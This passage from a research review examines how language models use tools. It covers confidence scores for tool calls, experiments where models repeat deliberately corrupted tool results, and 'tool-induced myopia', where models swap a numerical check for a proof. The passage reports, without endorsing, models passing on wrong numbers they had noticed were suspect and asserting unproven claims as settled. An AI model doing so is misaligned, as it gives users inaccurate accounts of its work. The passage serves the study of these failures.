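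Problem difficulty could produce the same relationship, because harder problems lead to both weaker reasoning and less certain code. Process reward models are also poor at assessing whether an argument is complete. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) used a different process reward model, which rated 93.0% of GPT-4.1-mini's solutions as sound but 57.5% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

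The Fibonacci problem suggests how the score could miss a premature call. A loop that adds the terms one by one is a very familiar program, so a model would probably write it with near-total confidence, without considering the size of 10^18. Each line of a fast doubling program can be written in more ways, so that program might well score lower.

Tests on other kinds of call give the score modest support. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested an equivalent average on eight small models. The chance that a correct call scored higher than an incorrect one was between 0.71 and 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the score was badly overconfident, since the average token probability was 0.97, above ATTC's threshold, while fewer than 90% of the calls were correct. In one wrong call, the model was nearly certain of almost every token,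 and the mistake was a single added argument. Adding up the uncertainty of all the tokens, which doesn't dilute such a mistake, usually worked slightly better than averaging it.

Confidence is an even weaker sign of whether a call suits the question. In one example from *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the area of a triangle called the only tool available, a body-mass-index calculator. A threshold on average token confidence stopped 24.8% of irrelevant calls and blocked 6.8% of necessary ones.

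For whole programs, which are closer to ATTC's case, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that even a model's confidence in the tenth of the tokens it was least sure of didn't reliably separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On one benchmark, two models were more confident in those tokens when the program was wrong. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that the lowest token probability tends to match correctness better than averages do.

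These studies test whether the call was right, but not whether the model had reasoned enough before making it. A direct test would hold the problem fixed, cut off the model's reasoning at different points before the call, and check whether ATTC's score falls. Even a perfectly accurate score could not prevent a premature call, because ATTC computes it after the model has written the code.

### Models that trust wrong results

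Other experiments find that models trust tools too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a Python interpreter and 300 single calculations, then secretly replaced the printed numbers with wrong ones. The models reported the wrong number 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without the tool. Rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

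When two Qwen3 thinking models gave the wrong number, their reasoning had mentioned the conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%, so noticing the problem was not enough. Instructing models to verify conflicting results with further calls cut the average rate of wrong numbers across six models from 40.2% to 30.4%, with no meaningful loss when the tool was working.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a tool returned a wrong result, four small instruction-tuned models kept their own correct answers to factual questions only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. These models answered from memory, whereas the models Xu and colleagues studied had written out a long derivation, which may be harder to abandon. The difference in trust may also come from the different models or from the focus on wrong attempts.

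ATTC does not protect against a faulty tool, because its score depends only on the code. If a model writes a program confidently and the interpreter returns a wrong number, ATTC still inserts the sentence telling the model to believe it. An alternative is to check every answer. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) corrupted one tool result in each of up to 31 mathematical problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. A compulsory check before the final answer restored both to 100%, while optional checks left them between 79% and 85%.

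The compulsory check made each model flag one correct result in 31 as wrong, but it did not change the final answer. However, the problems were easy enough to solve without the tool, and a model that repeated the corrupted call received the true value. A model might not recover as easily on a problem that needs the tool.

### When a numerical check replaces the argument

A model can also misuse a correct result by substituting it for an argument, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call *tool-induced myopia*. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient, and ran seven models on 1,000 of them with and without a Python interpreter. Two human annotators checked 40 problems and agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's selections.

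Among solutions with correct answers, they measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing. They also had GPT-5 compare each model's solutions with and without the tool and choose the one with fewer errors. The table shows percentages, and every column except the last gives values without and with Python.

| Model | Correct answers | Reference steps missing | Comparisons won by the solution with Python |
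|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average of seven | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe a consistent decline in reasoning, but the average effect is small. The two models that gained most from Python, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, also won at least half of the comparisons when they used it. The rise in missing steps may partly be due to problem difficulty, because a model with Python solves more problems and the extra ones are probably harder.

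Solutions with more calls had worse reasoning. The version without Python won more comparisons as the other version made more calls. Problem difficulty is a less likely explanation because both versions had solved the same problem. With Python, arithmetic mistakes became rarer, but faulty logic and unsupported assumptions became more common.

The researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model. They considered only solutions that had lost the comparison and that a process reward model had flagged, and chose those with the most missing steps. They found the fault in 54.3% of the 70. Because these were the most suspicious solutions, that rate can't be applied to all of them.

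In one case, o4-mini had to find how many cells of a 7 × 7 board a "lame king" can visit without repeating one. The piece starts in a corner and moves like a chess king, but it must change columns on every move. The model correctly answered 43. It cited a computer search for the route and asserted without proof that no longer route exists, though the proof is short. Every move changes the column by one, so the route alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 cells, so the route can include at most 22 cells from the odd columns, or 43 in all.

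In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Its program found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model took this as strong evidence that there were no others. If the first number is n, the two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the third is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), so n is at most 6. Checking those six cases by program is therefore a complete proof.

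ATTC could make this fault more common because its trust sentence steers the model towards answering directly from the tool's output. Xu and colleagues graded only final answers, so their results would not show it.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was to tell the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. This lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, and GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better than the original ones with Python in 52.7% of comparisons. The second was training it to favor fuller reasoning over tool-dependent versions of the same solution. The trained model's solutions were rated better in 58.2% of comparisons, and its accuracy was 27.6%, or six more problems solved out of 1,000 than the original model.
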